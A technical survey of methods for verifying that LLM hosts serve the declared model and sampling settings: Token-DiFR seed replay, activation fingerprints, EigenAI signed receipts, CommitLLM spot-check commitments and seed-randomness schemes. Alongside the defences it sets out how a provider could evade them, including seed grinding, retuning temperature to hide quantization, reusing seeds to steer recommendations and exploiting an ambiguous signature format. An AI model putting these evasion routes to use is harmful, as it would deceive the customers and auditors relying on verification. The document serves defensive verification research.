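SYNTHETIC-2 used a new version of the checks, TOPLOC v2. Prime Intellect said in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the announcement that opened the run, that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling, including speculative decoding and text from another source. TOPLOC v2 adds reproducible Gumbel noise so that a verifier can estimate which token the sampler should have picked, a method the next section examines in detail. Prime Intellect promised a paper on it, but neither announcement gives its error rate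 for sampling or explains who chooses the noise. A worker who could choose the noise could still try several seeds, which the later Reliquary network tries to prevent by fixing the noise itself.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its next flagship model for two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 processors. Its account of the infrastructure mentions neither untrusted workers nor TOPLOC. The company also updated the model's weights while answers were still being generated, so different parts of the same answer could come from different versions of the model. A validator checking such an answer with a fingerprint would need to know which version generated each part.

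## Token-DiFR: repeating the draw with the same seed

Prime Intellect's validators could see how probable each token was, but not whether the worker's sampler had drawn it. With Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference"), a verifier checks this by repeating each draw with the provider's seed and measuring how far the delivered token's score fell below the top score. The provider runs its usual software and shares only the seed in addition to its normal output. Karvonen and colleagues published the method in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

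### Scoring one token

The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model and works through these steps:

1. Run the prompt and the finished answer through the model by prefill, which gives the logits at every position.
2. Discard the tokens that the declared top-k and top-p exclude.
3. Regenerate the Gumbel noise for each position from the seed.
4. Multiply the noise by the temperature and add it to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one the provider should have delivered.
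5. Subtract the delivered token's total from the highest total.

If $v$ is the verifier's token and $c$ the token the provider claims to have drawn, the score is the gap

$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c).$$

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. In the three-token example from the first section, the totals at temperature 1 were 2.1 for A, 2.5 for B and −0.3 for C, so the provider should deliver B. The gap is 0.4 if it claims A instead, and 2.8 if it claims C.

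Because the verifier feeds in the provider's own text, a disagreement at one position does not affect the positions after it.

The formula also shows how large a gap each kind of tampering can cause. A provider that secretly samples at temperature $T'$ picks the token with the highest $z + T'g$, and a line of algebra then gives

$$\delta \le (T' - T)(g_c - g_v).$$

If the provider samples at temperature 1.1 instead of the declared 1.0, the gap is at most a tenth of the difference in noise between the delivered and expected tokens, so it rarely exceeds a few tenths. A secret logit bias of $b$ on the delivered token causes a gap of at most $b$. Both limits assume that the declared filters allow the delivered token; otherwise, the gap is infinite.

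Samplers that use the inverse-CDF method need a different score, because they draw one number $u$ per token. The claimed token occupies an interval of the running totals, from $F_{c-1}$ to $F_c$, and an exact replay would require $u$ to fall inside it. To allow for rounding, Karvonen and colleagues treat $u$ as uncertain, with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute the probability that it falls in the interval:

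$$\log\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{F_c-u}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{F_{c-1}-u}{\sigma}\right) + \varepsilon\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. In the example, token B's interval runs from 0.665 to 0.910. With $u = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the probability for B is 99.98%. Token A's interval ends 3.5 standard deviations below $u$, so A gets 0.02%, and C gets practically zero.

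For samplers that fit neither formula, the verifier can simulate the rounding. It adds small random errors to the logits, runs the provider's sampling code, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The score is the logarithm of the share of runs that return the claimed token.

### From gaps to a verdict

One infinite gap would make the average infinite, so the verifier clips all gaps at a maximum. Karvonen and colleagues set the maximum at a high percentile of the gaps from honest runs. The 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting quantized weights. The 99.999th was better for rare bugs, where the evidence consists of a few very large gaps. Choosing a suitable percentile could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

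The verifier then averages the clipped gaps over a batch of tokens, from one answer or many, and compares the average with a threshold. To calibrate the threshold, the verifier measures the gaps in text that trusted machines generate with the declared settings. A verifier who accepts several types of hardware can pool the calibration results from each. The test flags only averages above the range seen in calibration, so it does not penalise a provider whose machines match the verifier's unusually well.

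Calibration has to use the precision the provider declared. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, also from ICML 2026, tested Token-DiFR on an attack in which the weights behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. With a full-precision reference, the method also flagged honest 4-bit versions of the three small models in the study. With an honest 4-bit reference, it flagged every malicious version and no honest one.

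### Detection on matching hardware

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that routes each token to a few of its sub-networks. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The paper reports approximately a million tokens per configuration, though its tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. The reference was vLLM on an H200 processor with 16-bit weights, temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 50 and a fixed seed.

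The honest variants changed the type of processor, the division of work between processors, or the serving program. Each faulty variant changed one thing. Two simulated a sampler bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose uniformly among the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column leaves out tokens the filters excluded.

| Configuration | Tokens that match | Tokens the verifier's filters exclude | Gap at the 99.9th percentile |
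|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, H200 | 99% | 0.04% | 0.12 |
| Honest, A100 | 99% | 0.04% | 0.12 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.04% | 8.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.92% | 2.69 |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 0.29% | 1.11 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 0.85% | 0.30 |
| Top-p 0.85 | 97% | 0.00% | 3.48 |
| Bug, top 2 | 99% | 0.28% | 2.45 |
| Bug, top 32 | 98% | 0.91% | 1.39 |

(The cache stores intermediate values for earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them.)

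Karvonen and colleagues report that when the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match, and where tokens differ, there are typically only two or three candidates. But 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's match even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is so probable that no plausible noise would change the choice. Only the remaining positions provide evidence about the sampler, so a seemingly high match rate can still mean that the seed was wrong.

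The columns also distinguish faults that a single average would combine. The higher temperature produced small gaps, as the inequality predicts, but the verifier's filters excluded about 20 times as many tokens as in the honest run. This is probably because vLLM applies temperature before top-p, so a higher temperature lets extra tokens past the provider's filter. When the provider's top-p is too strict, every delivered token passes the verifier's looser filter, but some gaps are large because the provider's filter removed the token that should have won.

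The paper measures detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stricter version counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches, and is rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5.

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Token-DiFR reliably detected a wrong seed or 4-bit weights within 100 to 500 tokens, and the 8-bit cache typically within 1,000 to 5,000. It separated every faulty configuration from the honest pool almost perfectly within a few thousand tokens, even when that pool included different types of hardware. It also detected 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank test of Zhu and colleagues could not do reliably.

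These verdicts apply to batches, so to judge a single answer the verifier has to look at individual gaps. In the honest Llama run, only about one gap in 10,000 exceeded 1.9, so a gap of 5 in a brand name would be suspicious. A token outside the filters is weaker evidence, because rounding can put a token just inside the provider's top-p and just outside the verifier's. At a rate of 0.04% per token, this happens at least once in roughly 18% of honest 500-token answers. The verifier may therefore miss a provider that forces one unlikely word into one answer, but it will catch a provider that does this regularly.

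### Mixed hardware and the larger Qwen model

Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B varied much more. When provider and verifier both used vLLM on an H200, 99.9% of tokens matched. The figure fell to 97% for text generated on an A100 and to 95% for text generated with Hugging Face's library. The honest Hugging Face run had an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left this run out of the main pool because they did not count differences comparable to those from an 8-bit cache as harmless noise.

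The table shows the stricter AUC for this model with the remaining honest runs pooled:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

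The paper's headline claim is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. A verifier who can tolerate only 1% false alarms needs somewhat more than 300 tokens.

The wrong temperature, 1.1, was undetectable at any batch size because it produces gaps of at most a few tenths, while 1% of the gaps in the honest A100 run exceeded 0.61. The noise in the honest run also masked the top-2 bug.

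For the bug, Karvonen and colleagues got better results by setting every gap below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaging only what remained, still clipping the largest gaps. This discards the many small disagreements that hardware causes and keeps the rare large ones that a broken sampler causes. With 10,000 tokens, the stricter AUC for the top-2 bug rose to 1. The fault that made Anthropic's sampler lose the most likely token should leave similar evidence, because a token with a 98% probability rarely loses the draw by a small margin.

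They did not report this scoring for the temperature error, and it is not an obvious remedy there because the gaps are too small. Two other methods did detect that error. Matching the verifier's hardware and software to the provider's made every fault detectable within a few thousand tokens. The other method was to measure the average log-likelihood, which shifts steadily with temperature. Since both scores use the same logits, a verifier can compute them together with almost no extra computation.

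### Hiding a cheaper model by retuning its temperature

A test based on average log-likelihood requires no seed, but it can miss a quantized model run at a lower temperature. The verifier takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the true model gave each token and averages it over many tokens. The paper calls this average the cross-entropy. Quantization raises it by making the model's choices slightly odder, and a lower temperature brings it back down by making them more predictable.

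In the three-token example, draws from the true model at temperature 1 have an average negative log-probability of 0.83. Suppose a cheaper model computes the logits as 1.5, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. Its draws average 0.98 under the true model. If the provider lowers the cheaper model's temperature to 0.65, the average returns to 0.83 and the provider passes the test.

Replaying the draw with the same seed still detects the substitution. Suppose the noise is 0.1 for token A and 1.0 for token B. The true model's totals are 2.1 for A and 2.0 for B, so the output should be A. The retuned model's totals are 1.57 and 1.65, so it outputs B, which is 0.1 below A under the true model. To avoid such gaps, the retuned model would have to pick the right token for each set of noise values, not just match the true model's token frequencies over time.

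Karvonen and colleagues ran this attack with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Configuration | Average negative log-likelihood | Gap at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| 4-bit weights, temperature 0.89 | 0.46 | 1.23 |

Under the attack, log-likelihood tests did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR stayed accurate. The attack even widened the larger gaps, because the provider now had the wrong temperature as well as the wrong weights. Without a seed, log-likelihood is still useful for detecting accidental faults, although it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for some of them, such as quantization.

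### Text that a model could have written

As explained in the INTELLECT-2 section for TOPLOC, a perfect activation fingerprint shows only that a text is reconstructable, meaning that the declared model produces the recorded internal values when it reads the text, even if the text came from somewhere else.

Karvonen and colleagues also built a fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which checks the forward pass but not the sampling. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix and multiply the model's internal values by it, which compresses thousands of numbers to as few as one or two. The verifier then measures the distance between the two results. For the same accuracy, this takes 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights perfectly with four tokens, even by the stricter measure. But when the sampling seed was wrong or the temperature was 1.1,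 its stricter AUC was about 0.51 after 16 tokens, barely better than guessing, because the forward pass was still correct.

Replay is a much stricter test, because each token must match the one drawn with the same seed. Text from a smaller model, or from a person, will keep producing mismatches wherever the right model was unsure. A provider can still let a small model draft the answer and use the large one to correct every mismatch, but the result is then exactly the text that the large model would have produced, so replay can't show that a small model was used.

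Replay needs thousands of tokens to detect subtle changes to the forward pass, because a matching token gives no evidence about the logits. Fingerprints detect such changes with far fewer tokens but don't detect dishonest sampling, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend both checks for critical uses.

### Spot checks at temperature zero

At temperature zero the noise drops out of the formula, and the gap is the highest logit minus the delivered token's logit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that because no seed is needed, customers can audit any host of an open-weight model without the host's cooperation.

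In November 2025, researchers tested Token-DiFR on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per host. For comparison, the researchers ran the model themselves with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit version and the 8-bit cache, consistent with its advertised setup. SiliconFlow came close to the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not that the answers are worse.

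*token-difr*, a software package for such audits, makes them cheap enough for ordinary customers. It sends 100 prompts to a host, collects up to 200 tokens for each and counts how many match the reference, for less than two cents. The package uses another commercial host, Fireworks, as its default reference, so the customer needs no graphics processor but has to trust Fireworks or check it separately. Its documentation gives typical causes of a low match rate:

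| Cause | Typical drop in the match rate |
|---|---|
| A different model | 20 points or more |
| A different system prompt | 5 to 20 points |
| Different formatting of the prompt | 1 to 5 points |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 1 to 3 points |
| Errors in converting text back to tokens | 1 to 3 points |

The last cause arises because most hosts return text, and different token sequences can spell the same text. It lowers the rate as much as 8-bit weights do, so a customer who sees a two-point drop cannot tell from the rate alone whether the host quantized the model.

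The greater weakness is that a provider can recognise the test, so it could run the full model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others. A perfect score at temperature zero also doesn't verify the temperature, top-p or random numbers used in ordinary requests. The method fails on models such as Kimi K3, whose official service samples at temperature 1 whatever the customer requests.

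### What the verifier has to know

To check an ordinary request, the verifier needs the model's weights, the exact prompt, the settings, the seed and the sampling code. Customers of closed models lack the weights, so only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, can run the check. The prompt includes any system instructions and the chat template. If the model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, the verifier needs that too, since every later logit depends on it. A provider that logs all this can have any past request checked.

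Sampling code is typically only a few dozen lines long, but it changes. The vLLM version that Karvonen and colleagues replayed gave each seeded request its own generator from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a newer sampler that computes the noise from the seed in a routine on the graphics processor. A verifier therefore cannot assume that the same seed gives the same noise in both. Karvonen and colleagues want hosts to adopt a common sampling algorithm, or at least offer one as an option.

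Many hosts could accept a customer's seed without slowing down. *Deterministic Inference*, from SGLang, explains that a seed sent with a request takes effect even when SGLang's deterministic mode is off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the average slowdown from that mode at 34%. Token-DiFR tolerates rounding differences, so it does not need this mode.

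The paper did not test speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for the large one. The standard acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities but can change which token a given seed produces. Suppose the large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, while the small one gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. If the small model drafts B, the rule accepts it with probability 24.5/40, or 61%. After a rejection, the sampler draws only from tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, in this case only A. Because the sampler uses random numbers to draft a token, to accept or reject it, and to choose a replacement, a verifier who repeats a plain Gumbel draw will often get a different token from the one an honest provider produced.

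To handle speculative decoding, Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement after a rejection, or the extra token that the large model adds when it accepts the whole draft. The verifier would then run both models by prefill and apply the matching rule to each token. They have not tested this, and speculative decoding has since become more complicated. vLLM (2026) describes a scheduler that decides at every step how much of a draft to check. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* also covers speculative decoding combined with required output formats, for which a verifier would also have to reconstruct the format's mask. The paper did not test constrained decoding either.

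*DICE*, a system from *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026), would help because it computes each random number from the request's seed and the token's position in the text, with separate streams for drafting, acceptance and replacement. It does this for speed, since processors can reproduce each other's draws without exchanging them. An auditor could reproduce the draws the same way, regardless of how the server had scheduled the work.

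### How much choice the provider keeps

The tolerance for rounding leaves the provider some freedom even when the seed is fixed. Suppose 1% of honest tokens differ from the verifier's because two totals are nearly tied. A 1,000-token answer then has about ten positions where either of two tokens would pass as rounding. The provider can pick the token it prefers at each one, which gives it a choice of roughly 1,000 texts. This is comparable to trying 1,000 seeds, although the provider cannot steer every answer this way because the near-ties occur at random positions.

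*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes how to remove the tolerance. If the provider records the hardware and software conditions listed in the first section, plus the exact weights and the batch size at each forward pass, the verifier can reproduce the logits bit for bit. The paper also describes a program that emulates several Nvidia processors on an ordinary CPU. This program reproduced a full forward pass of a small model. A few low-level routines still add numbers in an unpredictable order, but among the models tested, only Kimi K2 Thinking gave varying results because of this. The records don't include sampling settings, so a verifier would still have to repeat the draw, but could then treat any gap above zero as a violation.

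Neither version of replay shows who chose the seed. A provider could try many seeds and return the answer it prefers, which is known as seed grinding. That answer would pass replay because every token in it was correctly sampled with the reported seed. The experiments fixed the seed in advance, so they did not test this. The customer can prevent seed grinding by sending the seed with the request. If the provider instead reveals the seed only afterwards, replay cannot show how many seeds it tried.

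A provider can also control its outputs by reusing a seed. *Break Step* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output, explains that in vLLM the noise for a seeded request depends only on the seed, the position and the token, so two requests with the same seed get the same noise. Each answer on its own is still an exact draw from the model's probabilities, so no test of a single request can reveal the reuse. Suppose an honest service would recommend a certain product to 5% of the customers who ask a particular question. A provider could find a seed that produces the recommendation and use it for everyone. Rounding aside, every customer who sends the same prompt would then get the recommendation, and each could replay the answer without finding anything wrong.

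## Receipts that record the seed and settings: EigenAI and CommitLLM

A verifier needs the provider's seed and settings to repeat a draw. If the provider reveals them only on request, it can first search for values that fit the text it has already delivered. Two designs from 2026 prevent this by having the provider issue a binding record, or receipt, with each answer. EigenAI makes the whole computation repeatable bit for bit, so a verifier can rerun the request and check that the result is identical. CommitLLM keeps the provider's normal serving, including its rounding differences, and lets a verifier inspect parts of the computation afterwards.

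### The request and the receipt in EigenAI

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service by the blockchain company Eigen Labs. It is meant for software that acts on a model's answer without a human in between, such as trading bots and automatic judges for prediction markets. Before the provider (called the operator) starts work, the customer signs a request that fixes everything that can affect the output:

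- the software package, identified by its hash, a short digest that changes if any part of the package changes
- the type of graphics processor and the version of its driver
- the decoding settings
- the seed
- the prompt, with commitments to any outside documents it refers to

The operator runs the request and signs a receipt containing the model's name and hashes of the request and the output. It also encrypts the request and output, stores them on a public network and includes a pointer to them in the receipt. The request contains the seed and settings, so its hash covers them too. To claim a different seed or temperature later, the operator would have to produce a different request with the same hash, which is practically impossible.

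The hash of the software package also identifies the exact sampling code, including the order in which it applies temperature and top-p. However, the hash shows only that the code hasn't changed. If the package contains a hidden logit bias, every rerun will reproduce the bias, so someone has to read the code before customers rely on it.

### Disputes and penalties

EigenAI accepts results by default and allows a fixed period for disputes. Anyone can ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request. This uses few resources but carries no penalty. In a full challenge, the system selects a larger committee of verifiers, weighted by their deposits. Each verifier works inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. The verifier can decrypt the stored request only inside this environment. It then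 reruns the request and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte.

If at least two thirds of the committee find a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one. The challenger and the verifiers receive part of the deposit.

Alves and colleagues give a simple condition for this to deter cheating. If $G$ is the operator's gain from a false answer, $S$ the deposit it would lose and $\pi$ the probability of a challenge, cheating loses money on average when

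$$(1-\pi)\,G - \pi S < 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

With a deposit of $1 million, a 1% chance of a challenge is enough to deter an operator from cheating to gain $10,000. If a false answer triggers a trade worth $1 million to the operator, the chance has to exceed 50%.

A single honest verifier can detect a wrong output, but punishing the operator requires a committee vote. An honest operator would lose its deposit if just over a third of the committee voted falsely. The design assumes that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposits are honest.

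### Does the computation really repeat?

Alves and colleagues tested whether outputs could be reproduced exactly on two separate machines with H100 processors, using 1,000 prompts for summarisation, reasoning and programming. They hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together after each run, and all the hashes matched over 10,000 runs. They also changed the batch size by up to 20% and ran other jobs on the same processors, and neither changed the results. They made the outputs reproducible by fixing the software versions and writing matrix routines that always add numbers in the same order.

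If the runs were independent, zero mismatches in 10,000 suggests a true mismatch rate below about 0.03%. But two machines are too few to learn much about faulty hardware. Defective memory changed some outputs during testing, and Eigen Labs now requires operators to turn on error correction. A byte-equality test cannot distinguish a memory error from fraud, so an honest operator could lose its deposit because of a hardware fault.

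Runs on an older processor, the A100, never matched those on the H100. The logits differed by only about 0.0000001, which would almost never change a token, but any difference changes a hash that includes the logits. The program described in the previous section reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary CPU, so *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, the announcement by Eigen Labs' cloud business, EigenCloud, goes too far when it says of the mismatch, "It's physics." Alves and colleagues list verification across processor types as future work, and for now operators and verifiers need the same type.

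In return, an exact rerun is much stricter than a check that tolerates rounding. With mixed hardware, Token-DiFR missed a temperature of 1.1 on the larger Qwen model. In the test with Llama 3.1 8B, that temperature changed roughly two tokens in 100 beyond the normal rounding differences, or about ten in a 500-token answer. An exact rerun can detect the change from just one of those tokens. The provider also can no longer choose between nearly tied tokens.

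The overhead is harder to judge. Each verifier must regenerate the answer token by token, which takes about as much computation as the operator used, while Token-DiFR can use prefill, which takes less. For the operator, Alves and colleagues report a 1.8% increase in latency, measured with eight requests in a batch. But according to EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview*, the live service doesn't batch requests. According to *LLM-42*, turning off batching severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle, and the 1.8% figure doesn't include that reduction. The deterministic mode that LMSYS measured at a 34% slowdown keeps batching.

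### What the live service signs

EigenCloud's documentation from early 2026 describes a much simpler record than the paper does. EigenCloud's *Use EigenAI* lists the options a customer can set, including the seed, temperature, top-p, two repetition penalties and the maximum length. According to EigenCloud's *Verify Signature*, the signature on the answer covers none of them:

| | Receipt in the paper | Signature in the live service |
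|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Name only |
| Prompt | Yes | Text only |
| Output | Yes | Text only |
| Seed | Yes | No |
| Decoding settings | Yes | No |
| Processor and software versions | Yes | No |

A customer who asked for temperature 0 but received an answer sampled at temperature 1 would therefore still have a valid signature. The customer could find the discrepancy by rerunning the request, but could not use the signature to prove to anyone else which temperature they had requested.

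The signed message has two further weaknesses. First, it joins the blockchain's identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output without separators, so someone could pass off the end of a prompt as the model's own words. In the documentation's example, the prompt is "HelloWorld" and the output is "AI response here", but the same signature also fits the prompt "Hello" with the output "WorldAI response here". Second, the message includes only the ordinary text of an answer. It omits tool calls, which are in a separate field and which a trading bot may use to move money. When a model calls a tool, the text can be empty, as it is in one of EigenCloud's examples.

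Other services already rely on these signatures. Recall's *Eigen A I* describes how an AI agent in one of Recall's competitions can earn a badge for verified inference by submitting the prompt, model name, output and signature. The submission has no field for the seed, so an agent's owner could run the same prompt with 20 seeds, act on the answer they prefer and submit only that one.

EigenCloud planned to publish its software so that anyone with H100 processors could rerun a request. Its documentation listed verification by independent operators as a later step, so the service did not yet have the committees and penalties described in the paper.

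### CommitLLM: opening parts of a normal run

Few large providers would give up batching or restrict themselves to one type of processor. CommitLLM asks for neither. CCSD (2026), a cryptography research centre at the University of Buenos Aires, announced it on 10 April with the software company LambdaClass. It is for models with public weights, and LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* describes the procedure:

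1. The verifier downloads the model's weights and prepares a secret set of check values from them.
2. The provider generates the answer on its usual software but keeps the intermediate values. With the answer, it sends a short receipt that commits it to those values, the prompt, the configuration, the random numbers used for sampling and the number of tokens.
3. The verifier picks some token positions and layers of the model. The provider sends the intermediate values for them, and the verifier confirms that they match the receipt.
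4. The verifier checks the calculations on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

The provider sends the receipt before it knows which parts the verifier will ask for, so it can't prepare correct values for those parts alone.

### Checking a matrix product with one random vector

Most of the work in a forward pass consists of multiplying large matrices of weights by lists of numbers. CommitLLM checks these products with a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the provider reports that multiplying the matrix $W$ by the list $x$ gives $y$. The verifier has chosen a secret random list $r$ and calculated $v = r^{\mathsf T}W$ in advance. It now only needs to check that

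$$v \cdot x = r \cdot y.$$

If the provider's answer is right, the two sides are always equal. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct product is (17, 39), and $v$ is (11, 16). The left side is 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151, and the right side is 2 × 17 + 3 × 39, also 151. If the provider reports (17, 40), the right side becomes 154 and the check fails.

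A provider that knew $r$ could construct a wrong answer that passes this check. For example, (20, 37) also gives 151, because its errors of +3 and −2 cancel when multiplied by 2 and 3. The verifier therefore keeps $r$ secret. If it chooses $r$ at random and does the arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$, a given wrong answer passes with probability $1/p$.

The check also takes much less computation than repeating the product. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, it takes 16,384 multiplications instead of about 67 million. It suits the models LambdaClass tested because their weights and intermediate values are 8-bit integers. Integer sums have no rounding error, so the provider's hardware and batch size don't affect the result.

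Lim and Yong point out that the verifier in such checks needs the weights to calculate $v$. A commitment to secret weights isn't enough, so CommitLLM works for open models, but a provider with a closed model would have to give an auditor access to the weights or use another kind of proof.

### From the committed state to the token

The receipt fixes the model's internal state just before the last layer of arithmetic. To check the sampler, the verifier starts from that state, recalculates the small remaining steps, checks the matrix product that gives the logits, and applies the committed settings and random numbers. The resulting token should match the one in the answer.

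Token-DiFR has to allow for differences between the provider's logits and the verifier's. CommitLLM avoids this at the final step because the verifier uses the provider's own committed values. The verifier can therefore detect a wrong temperature or an undeclared bias whenever it changes a token at a position the verifier opens. If the provider used a setting that the verifier's program does not support, the audit fails. LambdaClass does not list the supported settings, so it is unclear whether a customer who requires JSON output, for example, could use the check.

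The verifier recalculates an earlier part of the computation, the attention step, which combines information from previous tokens. It accepts small differences there because the provider's 16-bit floating-point arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly. For texts longer than 1,000 tokens, the largest difference was 8 steps on the 8-bit scale for Qwen2.5 7B and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and over 99.8% of values were within one step. A provider might be able to adjust values within such a margin to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. LambdaClass reports no test of this, and its figures for the margin don't cover the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

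### What CommitLLM costs

Recording the intermediate values adds 12 to 14% to the work of generating an answer. LambdaClass says that computing the commitment afterwards takes more work than the recording, but gives no figure. The prototype computes the commitment before the request finishes, though a production system could postpone it. The provider also has to store the intermediate values until the audit period ends.

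CCSD and LambdaClass both report that a routine audit of the 70B model, which covers 10 of its 80 layers, takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token. A full audit takes about 10 milliseconds per token. At those rates, a verifier could check every token of a 500-token answer in under a second with a routine audit, or in about five seconds with a full one.

The number of tokens the verifier should open depends on how the provider cheats. If the provider uses the wrong weights throughout, almost any opened token will reveal it. If it forces a single brand name into a 500-token answer, opening 50 random positions finds the forced token only 10% of the time. Opening all 500 is feasible in terms of processor time, but the provider would have to send far more data, and LambdaClass lists audit bandwidth as one of the main overheads.

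### One valid receipt, many discarded answers

With either design, a successful check shows that the text follows from the recorded seed and settings. Like same-seed replay, the check can't detect seed grinding, because a provider that chooses its own seed can discard answers before it issues a receipt.

LambdaClass does not say who supplies the random numbers in CommitLLM. If the provider does, it can try several seeds and keep the answer it prefers. It can also record the intermediate values only when it reruns the chosen seed, which avoids the 12 to 14% overhead on the answers it discards.

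EigenAI's design closes this gap for customers who choose their own seed, because the signed request fixes the seed before the operator starts. Only one output then passes a rerun. The operator must see both the customer's text and the output, since the protocol has it run the model and encrypt the output, although one table in the paper lists it as never seeing the text. It can therefore still pretend that a request failed when it dislikes the result. If the customer tries again with a new seed, the operator gets a second draw, which raises the chance of a 5% outcome to almost 10%. A customer can avoid this by resending the same seed.

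When a customer sends no seed, EigenCloud uses a fixed default seed. The company could have picked one that gives an answer it prefers to one common question, but it can't adjust the seed for each request without breaking its own rule.

Even if the customer chose the seed, the provider would have a little more freedom with CommitLLM than with EigenAI. CommitLLM accepts any honest run, and honest runs can produce different text. A provider could repeat a request at different batch sizes, get a valid receipt for each run, and keep the text it prefers. The 8-bit arithmetic should make such differences rarer, but LambdaClass does not report how often they occur.

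Letting the customer choose the seed protects the customer but not others who rely on the answer. If a prediction market uses EigenAI as its judge and the model would rule "yes" with 30% of seeds, a trader who has bet on "yes" and can submit the request needs to try only three or four seeds on average. Exact repeatability makes this easier, because the trader can search on a rented H100 and send the operator only the winning seed. The public log then contains one request and one correct receipt, so no challenge can succeed. Running the judge at temperature zero stops the seed from affecting the answer, but the trader can still try different wordings of the question. To prevent both, the market would have to fix the prompt first and then take the seed from a source that neither the trader nor the operator can influence.

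## Random numbers the provider cannot choose: beacons, verifiable functions and the Reliquary network

The prediction market in the previous section needed a seed that neither the trader nor the operator could influence. Most customers only need a seed that the provider cannot choose. A provider's promise to use a hardware noise source isn't enough, because a client who receives a random sample over the internet cannot tell whether it came from the claimed source or whether the sender prepared it in advance (*Verifiable Random Sampling*, 2026).

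A method for fixing the seed has to withstand grinding, prediction and refusal. Prediction means learning the seed early enough to adapt the request to it, and refusal means seeing the result and then pretending that the request failed.

### Four sources for a seed

The simplest source of random numbers is the customer, as in EigenAI's signed requests. Only the customer can then grind, meaning try many numbers until one gives the output they want. This is harmless unless somebody else relies on the answer.

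Alternatively, the provider and the customer can both contribute to the seed. Before any requests arrive, the provider picks a secret number for each future request and publishes a commitment to it. The customer then sends a random number, called a nonce, and the seed is a hash of the two numbers. For example, if the numbers were added instead of hashed and only the last two digits were kept, 37 from the provider and 85 from the customer would give 22. Neither side could aim for 22, because each fixed its number without knowing the other's.

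Whoever learns the result first can still back out. In *VRaaS*, Gorman, Hanzlik and colleagues found this weakness in Pyth, a service that supplies random numbers to programs on blockchains (shared public ledgers). The customer chooses a number, sends only its hash, receives the server's number, and combines the two numbers. To complete the request, the customer must then submit the server's number to the ledger. A customer who dislikes the result can choose not to submit it, and nobody else can finish the calculation because the customer's number is still secret.

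In a language-model service, the provider has to learn the seed first because it needs it to generate the answer. No commitment scheme can stop it from reading the answer, withholding it and blaming a server crash. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), which covers public randomness built from such commitments, notes that existing designs often trade freedom from bias against liveness, the guarantee that a result appears at all.

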